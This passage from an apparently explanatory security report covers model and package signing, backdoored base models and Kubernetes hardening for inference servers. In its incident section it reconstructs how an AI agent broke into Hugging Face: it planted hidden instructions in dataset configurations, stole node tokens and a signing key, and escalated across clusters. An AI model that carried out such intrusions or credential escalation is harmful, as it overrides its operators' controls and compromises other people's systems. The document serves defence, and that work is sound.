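A bill of materials doesn't block anything by itself. It is most useful after an incident, when the insurer needs to know which of its images contain LiteLLM 1.82.8. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif objects that the CycloneDX and SPDX formats record where a model came from without any cryptographic proof.

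Publishers can sign a list of an image's packages or a model's training data, but the signature shows only who wrote the list. Engineers can check the package list against the image itself, but they have no way to check the training data list from the finished weights.

### Four attacks and what the checks would have changed

| Attack | Pinned digest | Signature | Build attestation | Bill of materials |
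| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model swapped in a registry | Stops it | Stops it if the insurer names the signer | Stops it if the insurer names the build process | Reveals it if someone compares the hashes |
| Wrapper altered on re-upload | No help with a first download | Stops it if it covers the wrapper and the insurer requires the original publisher | Same conditions as a signature | Little help |
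| Package published with a stolen token | Stops it until someone updates the pin | Helps only if the project normally signs | Stops it if the insurer requires the project's own build process | Helps find affected machines |
| Base model poisoned before signing | No help | No help | No help in most cases | Helps find models derived from it |

#### A swapped model

The altered image in Oliveira and Fiser's test is the easiest case for signature checks. A policy requiring a signature from the insurer's release process would have refused it, even if the deployment file used the tag "latest". The attacker could delete the signatures from an open registry, but then new pods would fail to start and someone would notice.

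#### An altered wrapper

Signing the weights didn't stop the attack by Arif and colleagues, because the signature didn't cover the wrapper. An OMS signature covers a wrapper stored in the model's directory, but not one in a separate demo application.

An attacker who re-uploads a genuine model with an altered wrapper can also remove the signature. Signing therefore helps here only if the insurer refuses unsigned models, because otherwise it wouldn't notice the removal.

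#### A stolen publishing token

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured what checks on publishing records would have done in real attacks. It studied an optional setting in pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. For example, the setting refuses a release without an attestation when earlier versions had one.

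He reconstructed 12 attacks on npm (the public index of JavaScript packages) and PyPI in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The rule would have flagged 17 releases in five of the attacks, all on packages that had previously published attestations or similar evidence. It would have missed the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx releases from March 2026, because neither project had earlier evidence for comparison.

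Attackers could also have got 15 of those 17 releases past the rule, because it checks only whether evidence exists, not whose it is. For 13 of them, an attestation from the attacker's own repository would have been enough. A user who specifies the expected repository would catch this. Waiting one day before installing new versions would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases.

The rule also blocks harmless software. It stopped the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. A single release caused 14 of the 16 failures among the most-downloaded packages. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for an old version of the semver package. LiteLLM adopted attestations after the March attack, but the rule would still have flagged 56 of its harmless releases within 90 days of the attack because those releases had no attestations.

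None of this helps if the attacker controls the project's own build process. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages published that way, and the rule flags none of them. In May 2026, attackers did the same to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The security company StepSecurity explained that an attestation confirms "which pipeline produced the artifact, not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended".

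TanStack learned of the compromise from outside researchers, not from its own alerts (InfoQ, 2026). It has since removed unsafe build steps and tightened its publishing controls. LiteLLM's malicious October release also had a valid signature, for the same reason.

#### A base model poisoned before signing

If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned web pages and then signs it, the model would pass every signature check because nobody has changed it since. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS announcement, says signing doesn't replace scanning. It gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose customers received validly signed updates containing malware.

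A build attestation that listed the training data would help only if someone then inspected the data. Records of origin are more useful after someone discovers the backdoor. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group within the standards organisation OASIS Open, set out a three-level plan for such records in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). According to CoSAI's summary, publishers first sign their models, then link the signatures to show which model came from which, and finally add structured statements that software can check against a policy. At the second level, the insurer could quickly find out whether its assistant descends from the poisoned model.

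### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. These include a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but not that Meta's weights were intact when NVIDIA received them.

IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore, partly to get feedback from users. OpenSSF says it has integrated model signing at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, but in the same article describes the work as an experiment and a prototype. Hugging Face matters more because it is larger. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face let users sign their changes to a repository but had no stated policy on signing.

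The tools are also new. Maruseac and colleagues call OMS "ready for adoption today", but the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the software alpha, an early stage of development.

Package signing seems to be much more common when registries require it than when it is optional. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in four public registries, including npm and PyPI, had an attestation for their latest release. Santos-Grueiro found signed build records for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. He counted only packages that release new versions regularly, so his figures are probably closer to the software the insurer installs. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a signature on every file, and he found signing keys for 99% of its packages.

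Few figures exist on how many users check signatures. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had switched on pnpm's rule, and 37.1% of them exempted at least one release.

Checking the signer's identity can also cause many false alarms. A Sigstore certificate from an automated build names the repository, the build file and the branch or version tag. When he compared the whole identity between releases, 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases raised an alert, often only because each release had a new tag. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%. He suggests requiring the same repository and build file but accepting any tag.

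### Keys, unsigned models and derivatives

A publisher that signs with a permanent key also has to get the public key to customers safely. NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace both, so the insurer should save a copy of the certificate and investigate if the published one ever changes.

Sigstore avoids the need for a permanent signing key, but someone who steals a publisher's account can still sign. Kaggle's prototype has the same weakness because it signs each upload automatically with the uploader's Kaggle identity. Signing on upload is still probably the only realistic way to cover a large hub, since the publishers of the two million Hugging Face models studied in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) are unlikely to all install a signing tool.

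A company that monitors Sigstore's log can discover models that a rogue insider has released in its name, but monitoring does not stop the release itself, contrary to Sigstore's claim.

If the insurer wants to use an unsigned model, its engineers can record the digests at the first download, test the model and sign their own copy. That signature doesn't prove where the model came from, but the check will fail if the copy changes later.

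Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. The insurer has to verify the base model before training, record the digests of the base model, data and training code, and sign the result. An adapter is simpler because the base model's files stay the same and only the adapter needs a new signature.

The original developer's signature also doesn't cover the quantised versions that volunteers make. The insurer can avoid relying on them by quantising the signed weights itself, which would also keep out chat templates that a volunteer had altered.

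### Official advice and independent rebuilding

Smith and Ingram, researchers at Sandia, a US national laboratory, recommend checking pre-trained models with checksums or signatures, using reputable platforms and testing models in isolation. Their advice is not government policy.

For ordinary software, standards bodies and government agencies recommend a more demanding check, according to Solarin and colleagues. An independent party rebuilds the package from its public source code and compares the result with the published file. This can reveal malware that an attacker added during the build, even if the package has a valid attestation, but not malicious code that was already in the source.

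Solarin's team tried this automatically on 34,005 packages. They rebuilt 49.1% of the PyPI packages without attestations, and 64.6% of those rebuilds matched the published package, allowing for harmless differences such as documentation. An outsider could therefore verify only about 32% of these packages (0.491 × 0.646). The sample already excluded packages that didn't link to public source code.

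Rebuilds often failed to match because the project hadn't recorded which versions of its build tools it used, or because its release process generated or edited files. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages with and without the information in their attestations, that information raised the share they could verify by at most 3.6 percentage points. Packages with attestations were easier to verify mostly because the projects that publish them have more careful habits.

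Rebuilding a model would require all its training data and a lot of GPU time. Even then, small rounding differences between GPUs would probably produce different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the original.

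## Limiting what a compromised container can reach

Checks on images and packages will let some attackers through, because a valid signature doesn't show that a file is harmless. The insurer should therefore assume that an attacker will eventually run code in one of its pods, and decide beforehand what that pod can reach.

*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack from the records of Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service. Cloud credentials left the cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in an inference pod. The attacker used no published software flaw and didn't escape the container. Hardly any security team can respond within 86 seconds, so only restrictions already in place could have kept the credentials in the cluster.

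### A serving pod with default settings

Suppose the engineers deploy vLLM with a short configuration that names only the image, the GPU and the port. The cluster also runs the gateway, the log viewer and the data-cleaning jobs. An attacker who gets code running in the vLLM pod can then use:

- the weights, the prompts and any passwords in the pod's settings, such as a token for downloading models
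- root's powers inside the container, unless the image's author chose another user, and a file system that accepts new files
- the service-account token that Kubernetes mounts in the pod
- the metadata service, which may hand out the node's cloud credentials
- every other pod in the cluster, and the whole internet

Under Kubernetes' usual access rules, the default service account's token allows little more than looking up which functions the API server offers. The token becomes dangerous when an administrator gives the account more rights to get one program working, because every pod that uses the account gets those rights too.

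Sharma and Sedai add that an inference pod may hold credentials for model stores, image registries and build systems. They report that 51% of the workload identities (accounts that programs use) they observed in production were completely inactive, so many programs probably have access that could be removed without causing problems.

### Applying the controls one at a time

#### No root and a read-only file system

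Engineers can configure Kubernetes to refuse to start a container as root, withhold root's special privileges and make the container's file system read-only. An attacker who compromises the container then can't install system packages, replace the server's Python files or use container escapes that need root.

vLLM still needs somewhere to put temporary files, so the engineers have to add a writable folder, and an attacker can keep tools there. An attacker can also run code in memory without saving anything. These settings make an escape harder but protect none of the secrets the pod can already read.

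Kubernetes (2026) also has a *rootless mode*, which runs the node's own components without root. This would limit what an attacker gains by breaking out of a container into one of those components. The feature reached beta in version 1.37, five years after its first release. It may not suit the insurer's GPU nodes soon, because NVIDIA's toolkit runs as root on the host when it sets up a container.

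#### No service-account token

Microsoft's *Disable service account auto mount* recommends not mounting the service account token for any application that doesn't call the API server. vLLM doesn't call it, so one line in the pod's configuration removes the token. An attacker in the container can still connect to the API server but has no credential to authenticate with.

The pod may still be able to get a stronger credential from the metadata service, as the agent at Hugging Face did.

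#### No metadata service

On Amazon's cloud, an operator can limit how many network hops the metadata service's reply may travel, so that it reaches programs on the node but not those in ordinary pods. On other clouds, a firewall rule can do the same. Either measure may fail for a pod that uses the node's own network connection.

If a pod fetches its weights from a storage bucket, engineers can give it its own identity that can read only that bucket. An attacker who steals that identity's credential can download the weights, which are already in the compromised pod.

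#### Network rules in both directions

A *network policy* is a Kubernetes rule that lists which connections a pod may accept or open. Once a policy for incoming traffic covers a pod, the network drops any incoming traffic the policy doesn't list, according to *Políticas de red*, ClickHouse's guide to the policies for its database operator. The policies in that guide don't restrict outgoing traffic, so copying them for an inference server wouldn't limit the connections it could open if compromised.

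ClickHouse also warns that policies work only if the cluster's network plugin enforces them. If the plugin doesn't, Kubernetes accepts the policy without an error, but the policy has no effect. The engineers should try a forbidden connection and check that it fails.

Network rules for the vLLM pod would allow only connections in from the gateway and the monitoring service, and out to the storage bucket and the cluster's DNS server, which translates names into addresses. An attacker in the pod could then no longer reach the log viewer, the claims database or a server on the internet. DNS would remain a narrow way out, because the attacker could hide data in the names that the pod looks up. If each lookup carries 100 bytes, one lookup is enough to steal a provider key, but copying 140 GB of weights would take 1.4 billion lookups.

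The gateway is harder to restrict because it has to reach outside providers. Standard network policies filter by IP address, not domain name, and a provider's addresses may change or belong to a hosting company with many other customers. If engineers allow all encrypted web traffic instead, an attacker can send stolen keys anywhere. A better option is an outbound proxy that allows connections only to the providers' domains. An attacker could still send data to their own account with an approved provider, but would have fewer places to send it.

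#### Credentials with narrow uses

Short-lived credentials, like the publishing tokens that PyPI issues, give a thief little time to use them. Engineers can also restrict a token to one *audience*, the service meant to accept it. The API server would then reject a token issued for the storage service.

trackr.live points out two limits of audiences. An attacker who is allowed to request new tokens can ask for the audience they want, and an attacker who has stolen the private signing key can write any audience into a forged token. The Hugging Face agent did both. Encrypting the cluster's stored secrets wouldn't have protected the signing key either, because the API server decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it.

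A hardware module or cloud key service can sign tokens without releasing the key. But an attacker who controls the program that requests signatures can still get anything signed, so trackr.live recommends a small separate signer that checks each token's owner, audience and lifetime before signing it.

Replacing a stolen key doesn't immediately end its use, because each service keeps a copy of the list of trusted keys and refreshes it on its own schedule. For any one service, a forged token stops working at the earlier of two times:

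end = min(token's expiry, removal of the old key + delay until the service refreshes its list)

If the insurer removes the old key at noon and one service refreshes its list of trusted keys every six hours, that service could accept forged tokens signed with the old key until 18:00. After that, it would reject them even if they were dated to last a month.

#### Logins on internal endpoints

Network policies usually identify pods by labels, and anyone who can create a pod in the right part of the cluster can label it as a gateway. vLLM should therefore also require a key or, with mutual TLS, a certificate. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's AI working group (CNAI WG) suggests SPIRE, which issues each container a unique identity that other programs can verify. Authentication protects vLLM from other pods, but not from an attacker already inside the vLLM pod.

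#### Separate nodes for untrusted work

The cleaning jobs open files from strangers, so the insurer should run them on dedicated nodes where the scheduler places no other pods. An attacker who breaks out of a cleaning job then finds no weights, prompts or provider keys on that machine.

Some system components, such as storage drivers and monitoring agents, usually run on every node, and an attacker with root on a node can take their credentials too. Running workloads on separate nodes therefore contains an attacker only if these components have narrow permissions.

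#### What remains

With every control in place, the attacker cannot reach the claims database, the cloud account or the other pods. They can still read the weights and incoming prompts, use the GPU and send false answers to the claims handlers. The server needs this access to do its job, so the insurer can only detect the break-in and replace the pod.

### Components that need the privileges

The insurer's cluster can't apply strict settings everywhere. Kubernetes defines three levels of pod security called *privileged*, *baseline* and *restricted*, and an administrator can enforce one in each *namespace*, a named section of the cluster. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Configurations*, the company's Network Operator, which installs drivers for fast network adapters, works only at the privileged level. At the two stricter levels, Kubernetes blocks some of the operator's pods because those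 pods use the host's network and folders.

Sharma and Sedai go further and say GPU nodes run privileged "by architectural necessity", so taking over a container often means taking over the node. This is truer of the pods that install drivers than of an inference server, which normally gets its GPU through the container toolkit and doesn't need privileged mode. The insurer can put the driver pods in their own namespace and let almost nobody create pods there. It should apply the restricted level to its own applications and separately make their file systems read-only, which that level doesn't require.

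An attacker who can create pods anywhere in the cluster would choose the privileged namespace, so that permission is as sensitive as root access on a node.

### The two incidents under the same controls

The table applies the controls to the July intrusion at Hugging Face and the March malware in LiteLLM. Its entries are inferences from published accounts of the attacks. Nobody has rerun either attack with the controls in place, and a blocked attacker might have found another way.

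| Control | Hugging Face agent | LiteLLM malware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No root, read-only file system | Would have gone ahead, because the loader itself could read the pod's secrets | Theft would have gone ahead; saving the backdoor might have failed |
| No service-account token | Would have gone ahead with the node's identity | Would have stopped the spread through the cluster |
| Metadata service blocked | Would have stopped the login as the node | Would have protected the node's cloud credentials but not keys in the pod's settings |
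| Outward connections restricted | Would have closed some channels but not the one through datasets | Would have stopped the upload if only named providers were allowed |
| Privileged pods refused | Would have stopped the takeover of eleven nodes by this route | Would have kept the backdoor off the nodes, if the rule covered Kubernetes' own namespace |
| Credentials limited to one cluster | Would have blocked the jump to other clusters | Little effect |
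| Logins on internal services | Little effect, because the agent had stolen valid credentials | Little effect, because the malware was already inside |
| Separate nodes for untrusted work | Uncertain, because the storage driver would probably have been there too | Little effect on a gateway that the company trusted |

Turning off the service-account token would have been the easiest defence against the spread of the LiteLLM malware, which depended on finding a usable token, according to Datadog. But the provider keys were in the gateway's own settings, and only restricting outbound traffic could have stopped the malware from sending them out.

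The same outward restriction would have done less at Hugging Face. The agent's external launchpad had no direct connection to the cluster, so the agent worked in a loop that SecureLayer7 describes:

1. It uploaded a dataset with a malicious configuration.
2. The production pod processed the dataset and carried out the hidden instruction.
3. The pod saved the result to another dataset that the agent controlled.
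4. The agent read that dataset through Hugging Face's public interface and planned its next instruction.

The worker's job was to read and write datasets, so a network rule that blocked this access would also have stopped the service. Hugging Face could perhaps have limited each worker to writing results for the dataset it was processing, which would have made the loop harder to run.

Shorter token lifetimes alone wouldn't have helped much. The agent obtained the storage driver's tokens, which were valid for 24 hours, and SecureLayer7 says it went from first running code in a pod to having administrator rights over several clusters in about 13 hours. With one-hour tokens, it would have had to request new ones repeatedly, which it could do for as long as it could log in as the node.

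Narrower credentials would have made a bigger difference. Anzenna reports that a single request to the internal connector returned the addresses and certificates of all the clusters behind it. Because the connector used the same unrestricted identity on every cluster, the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second. With a separate identity for each cluster, the agent would have needed a second stolen credential to take over the other.

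Delinea's *Every credential was a read* divides the agent's escalation into twelve steps. In ten, the agent read something, and in the other two it made a token from what it had read. Delinea sells login management products, so this report suits its business, but the steps match those in the other reports. A rule against running unknown programs would have missed most of these steps, whereas limits on which secrets a pod or account may read would have affected them directly.

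The companies' own statements give firmer evidence on a few controls. Hugging Face introduced stricter admission controls after the intrusion, which suggests that it considered the earlier ones too weak. The list of approved addresses blocked the agent's first attempts on the metadata service, and the execution policy kept its changes out of the build scripts. These are the clearest cases of a control working against this attacker, and neither required anyone to respond to an alarm.

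### Noticing an intruder in an inference pod

An inference server starts, reads the model weights, opens the GPU and a network port, and then answers requests from a few known programs. Once the model has loaded, the server rarely starts other programs or contacts new addresses.

A *runtime monitor* such as Falco watches the system calls that containers make and raises an alarm when they depart from the expected pattern. Engineers might set it to report when a container starts a command shell, runs a download tool or connects to an unknown address. A shell is suspicious because vLLM doesn't need one to answer a prompt, but intruders often use one to explore the system.

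#### When suspicious behaviour is normal

Data-cleaning jobs are harder to monitor because they start many programs and open many files. Some inference pods are also noisy. Sharma and Sedai report that software installations inside running pods happen thousands of times a day across production clusters, so security teams have learned to ignore them. Calls to the metadata service are just as easy to overlook.

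Restrictions make these events useful warning signs again. If the insurer puts every package in the image and blocks the metadata service, a running pod has no legitimate reason to install software or request the node's credentials, so a single attempt justifies an alarm.

Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends watching for behavior that an attacker can't easily avoid, such as collecting credentials and using them from an unusual place. An attacker can rename a tool but still has to use the stolen password. Elastic also describes signs that an AI agent is at work, including repeated commands that had already succeeded and skilled steps followed by malformed ones. These signs may help someone investigating an existing alarm, but a person's script can make the same mistakes.

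#### Signs in the cluster's own records

The API server can keep an *audit log* of who asked it to do what. Amazon's managed service leaves this log off by default, so the insurer would have to turn it on before an incident.

trackr.live suggests looking for accounts that ask the API server what they are allowed to do. Management tools ask this regularly, so engineers first have to learn which ones do. An inference pod's account has no such habit, and a node that asks about permissions in Kubernetes' own namespace is suspicious too.

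Requests for new service-account tokens are less useful as an alarm on their own, because a cluster with 300 pods and one-hour tokens makes at least 7,200 a day (300 × 24). A better alarm would report any node that requests a token for an account that none of its pods use. The monitor would need an up-to-date list of which pods run where, and according to trackr.live, such a list can silently stop updating.

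Some theft leaves no record in the API server's logs. An intruder with root on a node can read secrets from its disk or memory without calling the API server. Someone with a stolen signing key can make tokens on their own computer, so the cluster receives only valid tokens.

Datadog recommends searching the audit log for the pod names the LiteLLM malware used, which is a good way to find old infections. A new attacker would choose other names, so the insurer also needs the general alarm for privileged pods.

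#### Mining that looks like inference

Attackers have mined cryptocurrency on open Ray clusters and chat servers. A miner is easy to notice on an ordinary web server because the processor suddenly becomes busy, but a busy GPU is normal on an inference server. The usual utilisation reading measures only the share of time that any program was running on the GPU, so a reading already close to 100% will barely change when a miner runs too.

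Comparing GPU use with the work done is more informative. Suppose the insurer's server produces 1,000 tokens per second while the GPU is busy half the time, and a miner then fills the gaps until it is busy 90% of the time:

- Before: 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000 tokens per busy second
- After: 1,000 / 0.9 ≈ 1,100 tokens per busy second

A drop of 44% should attract attention, but a cautious miner could take much less, and the ratio also changes with prompt length and the number of concurrent users. Engineers can also check quiet hours, because a GPU that is busy when nobody has sent a request needs an explanation.

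A miner usually has to contact an outside server to collect its work and report results. The outbound network rules described above would block that connection, which is probably more reliable than recognising mining from GPU readings.

### What published guidance recommends

The CNAI WG's paper on AI security, a draft for wider review, recommends giving each container minimal permissions, restricting traffic between pods and monitoring them while they run. SANS Internet Storm Center drew similar lessons from the Hugging Face intrusion: least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that programs use. Elastic also recommends blocking the metadata service, refusing privileged pods by default and giving connectors a separate identity for each cluster.

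The CNAI WG's passage on isolation and runtime security doesn't mention the metadata service, although attackers used it or tried to in both incidents. Elastic had the advantage of writing its list after the intrusion, when it knew what the agent had done. The CNAI WG does acknowledge in its draft that existing security tools often overlook GPU workloads and that policies made for AI are largely missing. NVIDIA's driver pods illustrate the difficulty, since a company that applied the stricter pod-security levels to every namespace would break its own network drivers.

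MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, and ATLAS, a counterpart for attacks on AI systems. Elastic maps the Hugging Face intrusion to eight ATT&CK entries and three ATLAS entries. One of the ATLAS entries, unsecured credentials, also appears among the ATT&CK entries. The other two describe the malicious dataset, so ATLAS mainly adds a description of the initial access. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* similarly reduces the attack to seven long-familiar steps. Standard container security advice therefore applies to most of what happened after the first pod was compromised.

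There is much less evidence on how well the advice works. The CNAI WG gives no measurements for the isolation controls it recommends, and Microsoft's entry on service-account tokens is a short instruction. Elastic replayed the intrusion through its own product, but it used invented data based on public reports and doesn't claim complete coverage. The strongest support still comes from the few controls that stopped the Hugging Face agent and from how the controls work, since a pod without a token, for example, can't use one.

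The insurer can test its own settings more easily than it can test the advice in general. Its engineers can run a harmless program in the vLLM pod to check whether it can write a file, find a token, call the metadata service, reach the log viewer and connect to an outside address. They should repeat the test after every change to the cluster, since a new network plugin could disable all network policies without an error message.
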